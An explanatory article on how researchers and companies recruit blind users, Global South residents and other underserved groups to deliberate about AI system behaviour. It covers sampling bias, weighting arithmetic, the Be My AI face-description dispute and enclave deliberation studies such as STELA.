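# How underserved and global populations deliberate about the values of AI systems

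## What it means to deliberate about AI values, and who is left out

Companies that build AI systems decide how those systems behave, including what they show and what they refuse. Since 2023, researchers and some of these companies have experimented with giving part of that decision to groups of ordinary people who discuss it first. Some experiments focus on people developers seldom hear from, such as blind users and residents of poorer countries.

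One question for such groups is how an image generator should draw people whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs its votes through software on a blockchain.) The typical stereotyped result is a female nurse and a male CEO. A developer could leave that alone, make the model vary the people it draws, or let the model guess from personal data about the user. Testing for accuracy can't settle the choice, because the prompt has no correct picture. Sharma and colleagues point out that companies mostly make these decisions at present, through internal content policies that they then build into training.

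### Values, and what counts as deliberating about them

AI values here are judgements about how an AI system should behave, such as whom it should depict when the user doesn't specify, or when it should refuse a request. They are narrower than moral values in general. Someone can care a great deal about equality between men and women and still think an image generator should mirror the actual workforce. More capable models won't make such disagreements go away. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make.

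Deliberation is discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may revise their views before deciding. Survey respondents answer alone, with whatever they know at the time. Focus group participants talk to each other, but researchers run the groups to find out what people think, and the participants needn't decide anything. In *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report on the same project, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues criticize much work with interviews, surveys and focus groups for lacking continuity and consensus. Their objection is reasonable when the goal is a decision, but an interview may well be better for finding out why a blind user gave up on an app.

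Rating model outputs is closer to how developers already work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training technique, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later use of a similar set-up to gather public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained their choices. The procedure did not include discussion among participants. OpenAI inferred general rules from the rankings and did not check the final proposals with the participants. The company acknowledges that people judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and says a better method would give them more time to deliberate.

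Perrigo (2024), in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, recalls an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". This assumes that people already have preferences. On a question like the nurse and the CEO, many people have probably never formed one, and their first answer may change once they talk with somebody who disagrees. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of ten experiments in public input that the company funded, reports that many of the teams found that opinions shifted, even from day to day. Unsettled views would produce that pattern, but so would a noisy questionnaire, so the finding is suggestive at best.

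Deliberation can succeed without ending in agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for proposals behind those ten experiments, counts a discussion as successful if participants move closer to consensus or better understand why others disagree.

A whole population can't deliberate together, so organisers often use a mini-public, a small group of ordinary people selected to deliberate on behalf of a larger population. In one type, the deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the population, give it information and small-group discussion, and then survey it again. For example, if support for letting an image generator use personal data fell from 50% to 35% between the two surveys, the organisers would treat 35% as an estimate of what the population would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the question.

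Representative sampling works poorly for small groups, though. If one person in a hundred is blind, a random sample of 500 will contain about five blind people, and the majority can outvote them. In its call, OpenAI notes that deliberation on questions about a minority may need to include more of its members than a proportional sample would.

### Whom the word "underserved" covers

An underserved group consists of people whom AI systems serve badly or whose views rarely reach developers. This definition is loose, and each study applies it differently. Sharma and colleagues write of harms that fall along lines of race, ethnicity, gender, ability and a person's place in global hierarchies, but their experiment involved blind users in the United States and people in Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The Global South, as these studies use the label, means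 the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Michele Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, instead starts with the system and asks whom it is most likely to affect. Part of her evidence comes from anti-poverty programmes, where the people affected all have low incomes but may have little else in common.

People grouped under a single label can have very different problems. A blind English speaker in the United States may want a fuller description of a photograph. In the Philippines, the news organisation Rappler, one of ten teams that OpenAI funded, had trouble transcribing its focus groups because readily available speech recognition tools handled Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. Another of the teams, Ubuntu-AI, addressed the problem of payment for African artists with a platform that pays them when their designs contribute to machine learning.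 A product feature, better language data and a payment scheme would each help one of these groups but do little for the other two. Even "Global South" on its own covers both a graduate in Dhaka who uses ChatGPT every day and a villager with no smartphone.

Researchers also separate the harms by type. In an allocative harm, a system withholds an opportunity or a resource from a group, as when a hiring filter screens out qualified applicants with disabilities. In a representational harm, it stigmatises or stereotypes the group. The female nurse and the male CEO are examples of the second type because they repeat a cliché about who does which work, though nobody loses a job through that one picture. OpenAI's safety documents add a third type, "quality of service", which fits the Filipino transcripts better than the other two.

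These harms can pull against each other, and a measure against one may cause another. That happened to blind users in 2023.

### The Be My AI dispute

Be My Eyes is a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In 2023 it began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer follow-up questions about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on the model, says that the pilot started in March with a group that grew to nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

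That summer the app stopped describing faces to some blind users. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, found that it now described faces as obscured for privacy reasons, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald reprinted. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI had serious reasons for the restriction. The model could recognise some public figures, and jurisdictions such as Illinois and Europe require consent before a company uses biometric data like a faceprint. OpenAI also worried about what the model might say about somebody's gender or emotional state. So a restriction that was partly a guard against representational harm took away information from blind people that sighted people get by looking.

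David Redmond, an app user who wrote about the episode as it unfolded, describes a change in September from blurring faces to blocking every image that contained one. Users were furious, many of them with Be My Eyes. On 18 September the company sided with them in a statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It left the legally complicated matter of identifying people by name for later. Users were asking for basic description, without which they struggled to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

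The next morning Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and shortly afterwards the descriptions came back. When Redmond asked, the chief executive confirmed that the feature was currently working and referred him to the earlier statement. A week after that statement, OpenAI wrote in its system card that it was designing ways for the app to describe people's features without naming them. The dispute ended in the users' favour, though Redmond noted that nobody had promised this would last. The timing makes it plausible that the protest influenced the companies, but doesn't prove it.

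Sharma and colleagues cite the episode in their earlier report as an example of unequal power in technology design. Blind users had been heard, however, and the system card records that testers repeatedly raised the matter of faces. They could give feedback on the product but had no part in the decision about it, and after the September block they resorted to expressing their anger publicly.

A deliberation among blind users would not have been enough to settle the matter properly, because the people in the photographs have a stake too. Redmond recognizes this and compares the question with guide dogs in taxis, where the passenger's right to travel with the dog has for years outranked the driver's objection to an animal in the car. He writes that neither society nor the law has decided the question of faces. Gilman's principle of giving influence to those whom a system is most likely to affect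 doesn't resolve it either, since someone must first judge whether the stranger in the background of a photo counts as one of them.

### The Democratic Inputs grants

Much of the research on public deliberation about AI values grew out of the OpenAI programme that paid for the ten experiments. According to Perrigo, seven OpenAI staff, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, met Colin Megill, a co-founder of the online discussion platform Pol.is, in early May 2023 to ask for his help. On 25 May, OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in a democratic process that could decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The results would not bind OpenAI, at least for now. OpenAI's sample questions included the two disputes above, over whom a model should draw when a prompt says only "a CEO" or "a nurse", and whether a model should be allowed to infer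 gender, race or emotion from a photograph.

The terms required each team to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October, about three months after the winners were due to be chosen. The call also favoured processes that could run online and grow large, with the caveat that this might sacrifice some of the benefits of meeting in person.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. The ten winners included Inclusive.AI, the project that led to Sharma and colleagues' experiment with blind and Global South participants. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) read all ten reports and heard from about half of the teams. They found that almost all the projects were variations on Pol.is, in which participants submit statements and vote on those of others, and a mathematical procedure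 then picks out the statements with broad support. They attribute this similarity to the call for applications, which demanded scale and used a Pol.is-like system as an illustration. Exceptions included a project that put people into small group video calls. But if Moats and Ganguly are right, much of the early evidence on "deliberation" about AI comes from people voting on one another's statements, which requires much less of them than replying to each other.

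In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. The team had two members when VentureBeat spoke to them. By February 2025 OpenAI was reporting pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Participants in the August 2025 ranking exercise had to be able to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. On average they agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and deferred or rejected others. As of March 2026 OpenAI still named collective alignment as one of its channels for public feedback, and its own staff had final approval of changes. In the company's main public exercise since the grants, then, employees did the deliberating,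 using rankings supplied by outsiders.

To interpret a claim that underserved people deliberated about AI and agreed on something, readers need to know who took part and which members of the group couldn't. They also need to know what the experiment compared, since a change in people's answers might come from the information, the discussion or the voting rule. Finally, they need to know whether people already agreed beforehand, came to agree by talking, or only seemed to agree because of how the organisers counted.

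## How participants are recruited, and who is still missing

To take part in a deliberation about AI, a person has to hear of it, qualify, agree to come and turn up. People drop out at every stage, and those who remain may think differently from those who left. The size of that difference depends largely on where the organisers start looking for participants.

### Snowball and social-media recruitment

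The cheapest method starts with people the researchers already know. They invite their contacts, ask them to pass the invitation on, and often post it on social media too. They then use a questionnaire to screen anyone interested. This method, called snowball sampling, suits groups that have no membership list, such as blind people who use ChatGPT, because one member often knows others. But people tend to know others like themselves, so a sample that starts with graduates will mostly consist of graduates. Researchers also can't calculate a valid margin of error, because they don't know how likely any given person was to be invited.

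Sharma and colleagues recruited for Inclusive.AI through their contacts, their Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to be at least 18, use a generative AI tool, and either come from the Global South or have a visual impairment. Each received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour of their time.

The participants were mostly young and well educated. About 77% were under 35, 60% were men and 73% held at least a bachelor's degree. Just over half (52.2%) used tools such as ChatGPT almost daily. About 5% had never used one or didn't know what an AI assistant was, although the screening should have excluded them.

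Sharma and colleagues write that they chose their mini-publics "to reflect the current demographic proportions" of blind users and people from the Global South. They give no population figures for comparison, and the claim is hard to believe. Even if every blind participant had a degree, roughly half of the Global South participants must have had one too, a far higher share than among adults in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan or Nigeria. Sight loss is most common in old age, yet fewer than a quarter of the whole sample were 35 or older.

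The paper doesn't make clear where all the participants lived. It says half the sample was in the Global South and half in the United States, but the group sizes in the results are 102 Global South participants and 75 blind Americans, and the introduction describes all 177 as US internet users. About 57% of the sample identified as Democrats or Republicans, which is more than the 50% or 42% who would be American by those two counts. Some people abroad may have picked the American party they liked better. Or some of the "Global South" participants may have moved to the United States, which is plausible because the snowball sampling started at American universities. A Bangladeshi student in Chicago can tell researchers a good deal about Bangladesh, but she doesn't have the same internet connection or government as someone in Dhaka.

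The voting rules can still be compared, since people from the same pool tried each one, but the way participants were recruited limits whom they can represent.

### Community organisations

Researchers can instead recruit through an organisation that people already trust, such as a disability charity, a church or a neighbourhood council. They first gain the support of a gatekeeper, a respected member of the group who introduces them to others. This reaches people who would ignore an advert on Facebook, and the organisation may also provide a room or an interpreter. However, the sample is biased towards the gatekeeper's own circle and misses people who never joined the organisation or who fell out with it.

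*Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a year and a half of this work on AI and public safety, including camera surveillance, in Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam. Many residents distrusted both researchers and the local government. They had taken part in studies whose results they never saw, which critics call "drive-by" research. Van Iersel and colleagues think this distrust may be well founded, because people with little time or money who have gained nothing from earlier studies are sensible to guard what they have.

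The gatekeepers warned that an immediate request for data would meet resistance, so the team first picked up litter, walked with the neighbourhood watch and baked cakes for local initiatives. They held workshops only later, where participants discussed photographs of the neighbourhood that they had sent in. The researchers learned that residents cared more about a free lunch, practical help or some influence on the municipality than about credit on a paper.

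The two community workshops had 12 and 18 participants, some of them students. Those are small numbers for so much work, but an online advert would probably have missed these people. Two of the gatekeepers also worked for the municipality, so the residents who distrusted it most may well have stayed away.

### Commercial online panels

A panel company keeps a database of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. When a client orders a sample, the company invites members until it has filled quotas, such as a set number of women aged 18 to 34. It may then weight the answers so that those from groups underrepresented in the sample count for more.

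Quotas on age and gender don't make an online sample representative where many people are offline. If half of a country's young women have no internet access, a company can fill its quota for young women, but only from the connected half. The offline half are more likely to be poor and rural. The problem can be worse among older people. A woman of 70 who joins an online panel in a country where few people her age use the internet is already unusual.

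In the deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs with Meta, the owner of Facebook, selection continues after people have joined a survey panel. In October 2023 they held a weekend of online discussions about AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov first surveyed members of its opt-in panels and asked whether they would be interested in taking part. The organisers invited some of the volunteers and kept the others as a control group, which only answered surveys.

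| Country | Surveyed | Interested | Invited | Took part | Turnout among invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4,003 | 1,533 | 1,061 | 336 | 31.7% |
| Germany | 4,272 | 1,296 | 1,005 | 402 | 40.0% |
| Spain | 3,987 | 1,290 | 940 | 414 | 44.0% |
| United States | 4,082 | 1,357 | 968 | 393 | 40.6% |
| Total | 16,344 | 5,476 | 3,974 | 1,545 | 38.9% |

Two thirds of the panel members weren't interested, and most of the interested members who were invited didn't take part. If the organisers had invited every volunteer and turnout had stayed the same, about 13% of the people surveyed would have taken part. Brazil had the highest share of volunteers and the lowest turnout. In each country, the participant total is within three of the number who completed the final survey, so it can't be used to work out how many people joined a discussion and left partway.

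Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say that the weighted results generalise to each country's population. YouGov weighted the results by raking, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each chosen characteristic, here mainly age, gender and education. Raking was worth doing, since 68% of the American participants had some tertiary education. But it can't correct for characteristics that YouGov left out, such as interest in AI. Around 60% of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Comparing participants with the control group can't show how volunteers differ from people who declined, because the control group's members had volunteered too.

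A year later the lab and Meta held another forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta reports 887 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) also lists a control group of 1,033. The organisers again recruited each country's sample separately. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a short account from the lab's parent centre, lists the languages as English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic. A Nigerian who speaks only Hausa, or an Indian who speaks only Tamil, could hardly have followed the discussion. A caption in the same account describes the participants as representative samples of the general population, but the methods section claims representativeness only for gender. Large majorities had used AI before, including nearly 70% in Turkey. Meta's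 next forum, in November 2025, had 503 participants from India and the United States.

Global Dialogues, a recurring survey by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, spreads a similar number of people across many more countries. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The project's *Global Dialogues* reports that the panel company Prolific supplies participants and their demographic data, and the software company Remesh hosts sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, in which people give their views and vote on those of others. Prolific says that it divides the sample by region and population size, and also by sex and country where it has many members.

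The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that participants in that round needed reliable internet access, that 67% were under 35, and that they were mostly urban and digitally engaged. It also says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. It was less careful when a reader asked about the methods of another round, replying that it had surveyed "a stratified representative sample".

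Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, put numbers on the gap. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, so this is partly an organisation checking its own survey. Their index compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 is a perfect match. If a population is half women and the sample is 60% women, the shares of women and men are each off by 0.1. Half the sum of those differences is 0.1, which is subtracted from 1 to give a score of 0.9. Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 on gender. When Hadfield and Konya split people by country, gender and age together, the average fell to 0.34. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79, because it can't fill 2,699 such groups in the right proportions, but Global Dialogues scored less than half of that.

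The index also covers religion and whether people live in towns or the countryside, but not education, disability or internet access, so a sample could get a perfect score without including any blind people.

### Probability samples

In a probability sample, researchers select people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. They might randomly draw districts from a national list, then households within each district, then one adult in each household. Interviewers who visit homes can reach people who have never been online. The Gallup World Poll uses randomly selected national samples, typically of about 1,000 people per country. For a survey in 142 countries in 2022 and 2023, Gallup interviewed people by phone where roughly 80% or more of the population had a phone, and face to face elsewhere.

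Afrobarometer, a large probability survey that covered 39 African countries in its ninth round, scores 0.63 for representativeness by country and urban or rural residence combined, and Global Dialogues scores 0.42, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* website. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the site measures Afrobarometer against those 39 countries and Global Dialogues against the whole world. Random selection also doesn't make up for countries that a survey leaves out. The World Values Survey interviews about 57,600 people per wave, but in only around 40 countries, and Hadfield and Konya give it 0.20 on country, gender and age, lower than Global Dialogues' score.

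Inclusive.AI, the 2023 Stanford forum and Global Dialogues did not use probability samples. Cost is an obvious reason. Another is that people who will answer an interviewer's questions on the doorstep for an hour may not give up a weekend to deliberate, so even a perfect random draw can end with a group of keen volunteers.

### What keeps people away

Blind participants often use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a page and names its buttons. It works well on a plain text forum but may fail on a voting page where people drag options into order or move an unlabelled slider. In research on image generators, blind participants must also judge images from someone else's description, and a description such as "a female nurse helps a male executive" already draws attention to gender.

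Live video also excludes people with poor internet access. On the platform Stanford used, software manages the speaking queue, encourages quiet members to talk and moves the group through the agenda. A person with a weak connection can miss her turn, and two days of video use a lot of mobile data. Bad connections and weekend work may both have contributed to Brazil's low turnout. Organisers can hold meetings in person instead. Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, describes a dialogue on the internet and AI that Missions Publiques ran during the pandemic. Some countries met in person and others online, and everyone watched introductory videos in local languages.

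It is hard to set the right payment for participants in different countries. Forty dollars for an hour is decent pay in the United States but a great deal of money in rural Pakistan, where it could persuade people with no interest in the subject to take part, or lead people to claim falsely that they qualify. A smaller sum might not cover childcare or lost wages elsewhere. Gift cards are less useful where the shop doesn't operate.

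Taking part can be risky for some people. In Inclusive.AI, 15.8% of participants declined to name a political affiliation. Sharma and colleagues say that most of them came from the Global South, where such a disclosure can be dangerous. The platform used pseudonyms, which helps protect participants, but the researchers suggest that future versions could check biometrics or identity documents to keep out fake accounts. Those checks would probably deter people who are already afraid to disclose their politics.

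Other people doubt that taking part is worth the effort. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% of participants said that a main thing stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything, and these were people who had agreed to join a dialogue. Residents may also fear what researchers will publish. Van Iersel and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which a Google News search for Moerwijk, another Dutch neighbourhood, returned stories about a plague of rats. A study of a poor area can add to such a reputation even when its facts are all true.

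The last barrier is unfamiliarity with AI. In her MIT thesis, *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, Raman (2024) argues that it limits what people can contribute. Her process, CALMA, therefore first introduces a community to the technology in a way that suits its circumstances, then uses what members say to work out how a language model should behave there. Inclusive.AI instead required experience with AI, which makes discussion quicker but excludes people whose views may differ. In the 2023 Stanford forum, chatbot users and non-users mostly agreed, but where they differed, non-users tended to be more cautious.

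Teaching people about AI first also carries a risk, because whoever explains it can influence the result. A villager who first learns of AI as a translation tool may judge it more favorably than one who first learns of it as a surveillance camera. Stanford took the sensible precautions of having an advisory committee check its briefing materials and giving participants arguments for and against each proposal.

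### When AI runs the discussion

AI could lower some of these barriers by translating or by summarising long discussions. It could also put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. They recruited participants from an online panel run by the polling firm Ipsos, with quotas on age, gender, region and education. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

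The researchers wrote descriptions of 12 tasks in a deliberation, such as choosing a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each respondent read six of these descriptions, chosen at random. A human did the task in three of them and an AI did it in the other three, also assigned at random. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process, for example whether it was fair and whether they trusted it.

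Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), against an average of 3.95. Rated quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32), against an average of 4.16. Both effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but the narrow intervals leave little doubt that they exist in this sample. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, the tasks for which many researchers expect it to be most useful. They rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones.

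The penalty depended on what people already thought of AI. It grew from 0.30 to about 0.43 for someone who scored one point above average on perceived AI risks but was otherwise average, and shrank to about 0.23 for someone one point above average on perceived benefits. An AI facilitator would therefore tend to lose the sceptics first, which is a serious flaw in a discussion about how AI should behave.

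Nobody in the experiment had to deliberate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no clear effect of income or education on interest, and suggest that money and time matter more when people have to spend them. The Stanford figures support this, since only 39% of the invited volunteers took part. Experience might reduce the penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention an earlier study in which people who had used an AI mediator were more satisfied with it than with a human one. But the Ipsos respondents were all online, so the survey may have missed the Germans most wary of technology, and the true penalty could be larger.

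In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, 77.2% of respondents said they would be more likely to join a community decision if an AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. This is compatible with the German result, because the question offered extra help, whereas the German experiment put an AI in a human's place. A Hausa speaker with no interpreter may be unable to participate at all without AI translation, and we can't infer from a German survey how she would choose.

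### What weighting can't repair

Organisers who know that their sample is unrepresentative usually weight the responses. Each person receives the weight q/p, where q is their group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. For example, an imaginary country that wants to know whether an image generator should use personal data about its users might recruit 1,000 people from an online panel.

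| Group | Share of adults | People in the sample | Support for using personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, online | 40% | 900 | 60% |
| Rural, online | 10% | 100 | 40% |
| Rural, offline | 50% | 0 | 20% |

True support is 38%. The raw sample gives 58%, because nine in ten of its members live in towns. The organisers know from the census that 60% of adults are rural, so they weight by town and countryside. Urban participants get a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and rural participants get 0.6/0.1, or 6. The estimate falls to 48%, which is closer but still ten points too high.

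Weighting also reduces precision. The result now depends heavily on 100 rural people, so a few unusual answers among them can change it. The loss is measured by the design effect, which here is the sum of q²/p over the two groups, where q is a group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. This gives 0.16/0.9 + 0.36/0.1, or about 3.8. Dividing 1,000 by 3.8 gives about 265, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 265 people.

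The loss is larger for Global Dialogues. Hadfield and Konya calculate that its roughly 1,075 respondents per round give an effective sample size of only 189 when estimates are weighted by country, gender and age. Weighting reduces the sample by a factor of about three, and the rest of the loss arises because their formula counts only respondents who fit a group in the population data. When they weight by country and urban or rural residence instead, the effective sample size drops to about 96, because online surveys reach so few rural people.

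The remaining ten points of error in the example come from the offline villagers. Their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined, so the organisers have let connected villagers stand in for them. That would work if the two groups agreed, but their support differs by 20 points, and because offline villagers are half the country, the overall estimate is off by ten. A panel of 100,000 people with the same make-up would still give 48%, and its smaller margin of error would make the wrong figure look more reliable. Interviewing 100 randomly chosen offline villagers face to face would help far more. It would put support in that group at around 20%, give or take eight points, and the organisers could then weight all three groups properly.

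A deliberation needs those villagers in the discussion as well. One of them might have asked what the image generator would infer about a woman who shares a phone with her whole family, and some of the urban participants might have changed their minds. Weighting the responses afterwards can't make up for the villagers' absence, because it only gives more weight to answers from people who never heard that question.

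## Whether groups should deliberate separately or together

If organisers manage to recruit ten offline villagers, they can seat them all together or put one in each of ten groups of townspeople. Seating them together is enclave deliberation, in which members of one disadvantaged group deliberate apart from others. Spreading them out lets every group hear from a villager, but leaves each villager with nobody in her group who shares her circumstances.

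The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "enclave deliberation" for talk among like-minded people, but groups that deliberate separately are not necessarily like-minded. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality*, distinguish enclaves whose members share an opinion on the issue, a position in relation to it, or a sense of identity. Blind users of an app that describes photographs share a position because they all depend on the descriptions, but they may disagree about whether it should describe strangers' faces. Much of the experimental evidence against enclaves comes from groups whose members shared an opinion before they started deliberating.

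### The case for separate groups

Theorists such as Nancy Fraser and Jane Mansbridge argued in the 1990s that people with little power need to confer among themselves to argue effectively in wider public debate. In *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016) extend this argument from political movements to organised forums. They quote Sunstein's observation that members of low-status groups "are often quiet within heterogeneous bodies". He argues that some isolation lets such groups develop arguments that the rest of society would otherwise never hear.

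Tokenism is one reason people stay quiet in mixed groups. The only blind person in a group of ten may feel that the others take her views as those of blind people in general, and she may worry that other blind people will accuse her of letting them down. People also tend to overestimate how much their own group agrees, so they keep their doubts to themselves. In a group of blind people, she might discover that several others share her doubts.

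Abdullah and colleagues also cite experiments by Karpowitz and Mendelberg in which women talked more in all-women discussion groups. They had the least voice and influence when they were a minority in a group that decided by majority vote, so the effect of mixing people depends partly on the decision rule.

A forum that Karpowitz and colleagues held in Silicon Valley in October 2006 shows that an enclave can raise issues its organisers had not planned to discuss. The 12 panel members, who considered whether cities should build their own broadband networks, all came from groups with low rates of home broadband, such as disabled, older or low-income people. Privacy was not on the agenda, although one of the organisers regularly taught about online privacy. After a blind participant described having his identity stolen, others voiced similar fears, and protecting users' privacy and security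 became a major part of the panel's recommendations. Abdullah and colleagues think the issue would probably have been less prominent if these people had been spread among better-off participants. That is plausible, but there was no mixed panel for comparison.

### The case against them

Sunstein also gave the best-known warning about enclaves, which is that they can produce group polarisation, where members who already lean one way move further in that direction as they talk. This can happen because most of the arguments they hear favour the majority's side, or because people who fear for their standing adjust their views to what the group seems to think.

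In a group of ten blind users, eight might lean towards letting an app describe every face in a photograph. They would have plenty of reasons to offer one another, while the two doubters would have fewer and might give up. Nobody would be speaking as a stranger in the background of someone else's picture. The group could agree unanimously without anyone having made the stranger's case properly.

Deliberating separately also creates a problem of legitimacy. Deliberation gets part of its authority from requiring participants to justify their views to the people a decision affects. A group that deliberates alone does not have to persuade outsiders, who do not have to answer its complaints either. Outsiders may then dismiss its conclusions as partisan.

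Abdullah and colleagues reply that a shift in opinion isn't a fault in itself. Americans who called for the abolition of slavery in the early 1800s were extremists by the standards of their day. Abdullah and colleagues would judge a shift by whether people changed their minds because they heard good reasons or because they felt pressure to conform. That seems right, but it makes polarisation harder to check, since surveys before and after the discussion can't distinguish between these causes.

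### Do like-minded groups become more extreme?

In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) tested whether talking to like-minded people hardens opinions. They surveyed people in Finland about immigration, invited some with permissive views and some with restrictive ones, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, and participants learned about as much in both kinds of group.

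According to Abdullah and colleagues, the permissive groups also became more permissive, so they polarised slightly. The participants who changed their views most reported feeling little pressure to do so.

Grönlund and colleagues conclude that norms of deliberation can keep like-minded groups from polarising. They randomised who was in each group but not whether the group followed those norms, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. Since every kind of group moved in the same direction, the cause might also have been the information they received or what people felt comfortable saying in an organised discussion.

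The preprint *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 participants, in like-minded or mixed groups, divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Deliberation consistently moved their decisions towards benchmarks of fairness, contrary to what theories of enclave deliberation predict.

Both experiments grouped people by opinion, the condition under which researchers most expect polarisation. The results are therefore fairly reassuring about enclaves of blind users or Nigerian villagers, whose opinions probably vary more. But the results don't show whether such people speak more freely among themselves.

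### STELA

*STELA* (SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment), a Google DeepMind study by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), used separate groups to draw up rules for chatbots. Its sessions took place between December 2022 and March 2023, before OpenAI announced its grants for public input, so it is early work in the field.

The 44 participants all lived in the United States and belonged to one of four groups historically marginalised there: women, African Americans, Latina/o/x people and Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute video sessions, with a different set of four to six people in each. Participants received $150.

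The researchers showed people conversations between a user and a chatbot rather than asking for their values in the abstract. To produce the conversations, they asked experts on abuse and discrimination to list typical themes of hateful speech about each group. They then prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to play both the chatbot and a user trying to provoke it. They picked borderline cases, neither obviously harmless nor very offensive, from hundreds of results per theme. Participants rated six to nine of these for appropriateness before the session, discussed each one with a professional moderator, and then rated it again anonymously.

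In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot encourages the user at first. After learning that they have worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that they are "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant would have preferred the chatbot to admit it couldn't judge and direct the user to someone who could.

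Two of the researchers, rather than the participants, wrote the rules. Working separately from their notes and the transcripts, they turned each criticism or suggested improvement into a provisional rule. For example, when somebody said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the comment became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers kept any rule either of them had found, merged similar ones from different sessions, and had outside experts check the wording against what participants had said. This left 38 rules.

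All four groups wanted accurate information with sources. They agreed that a chatbot should avoid harmful stereotypes, keep personal opinions to itself, make no assumptions about the user and show no prejudice for or against a group. They differed in emphasis:

| Group | People | Most common kind of rule | Distinctive concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 11 | Helpful and humble (5 each of 27) | No guessing someone's race from skin colour |
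| Southeast Asian | 12 | Helpful (8 of 30) | No denigrating language about a group's culture or customs |
| Latina/o/x | 9 | Helpful and impartial (5 each of 21) | No use of "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants |
| Women | 12 | Considerate (4 of 21) | Inclusion of different identities, abilities and body types |

"Humble" here means admitting uncertainty and not making assumptions about the user. A rule could count under several headings, so the totals add up to more than the number of rules.

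These differences involve a few rules, and each group had discussed different conversations. The Southeast Asian participants may have produced the most rules about helpfulness because they had just read bad advice about a scholarship. The agreement between groups is more convincing because they made the same requests after reading different material. Still, the researchers' merging will have made the shared rules look more alike than the participants' own statements were.

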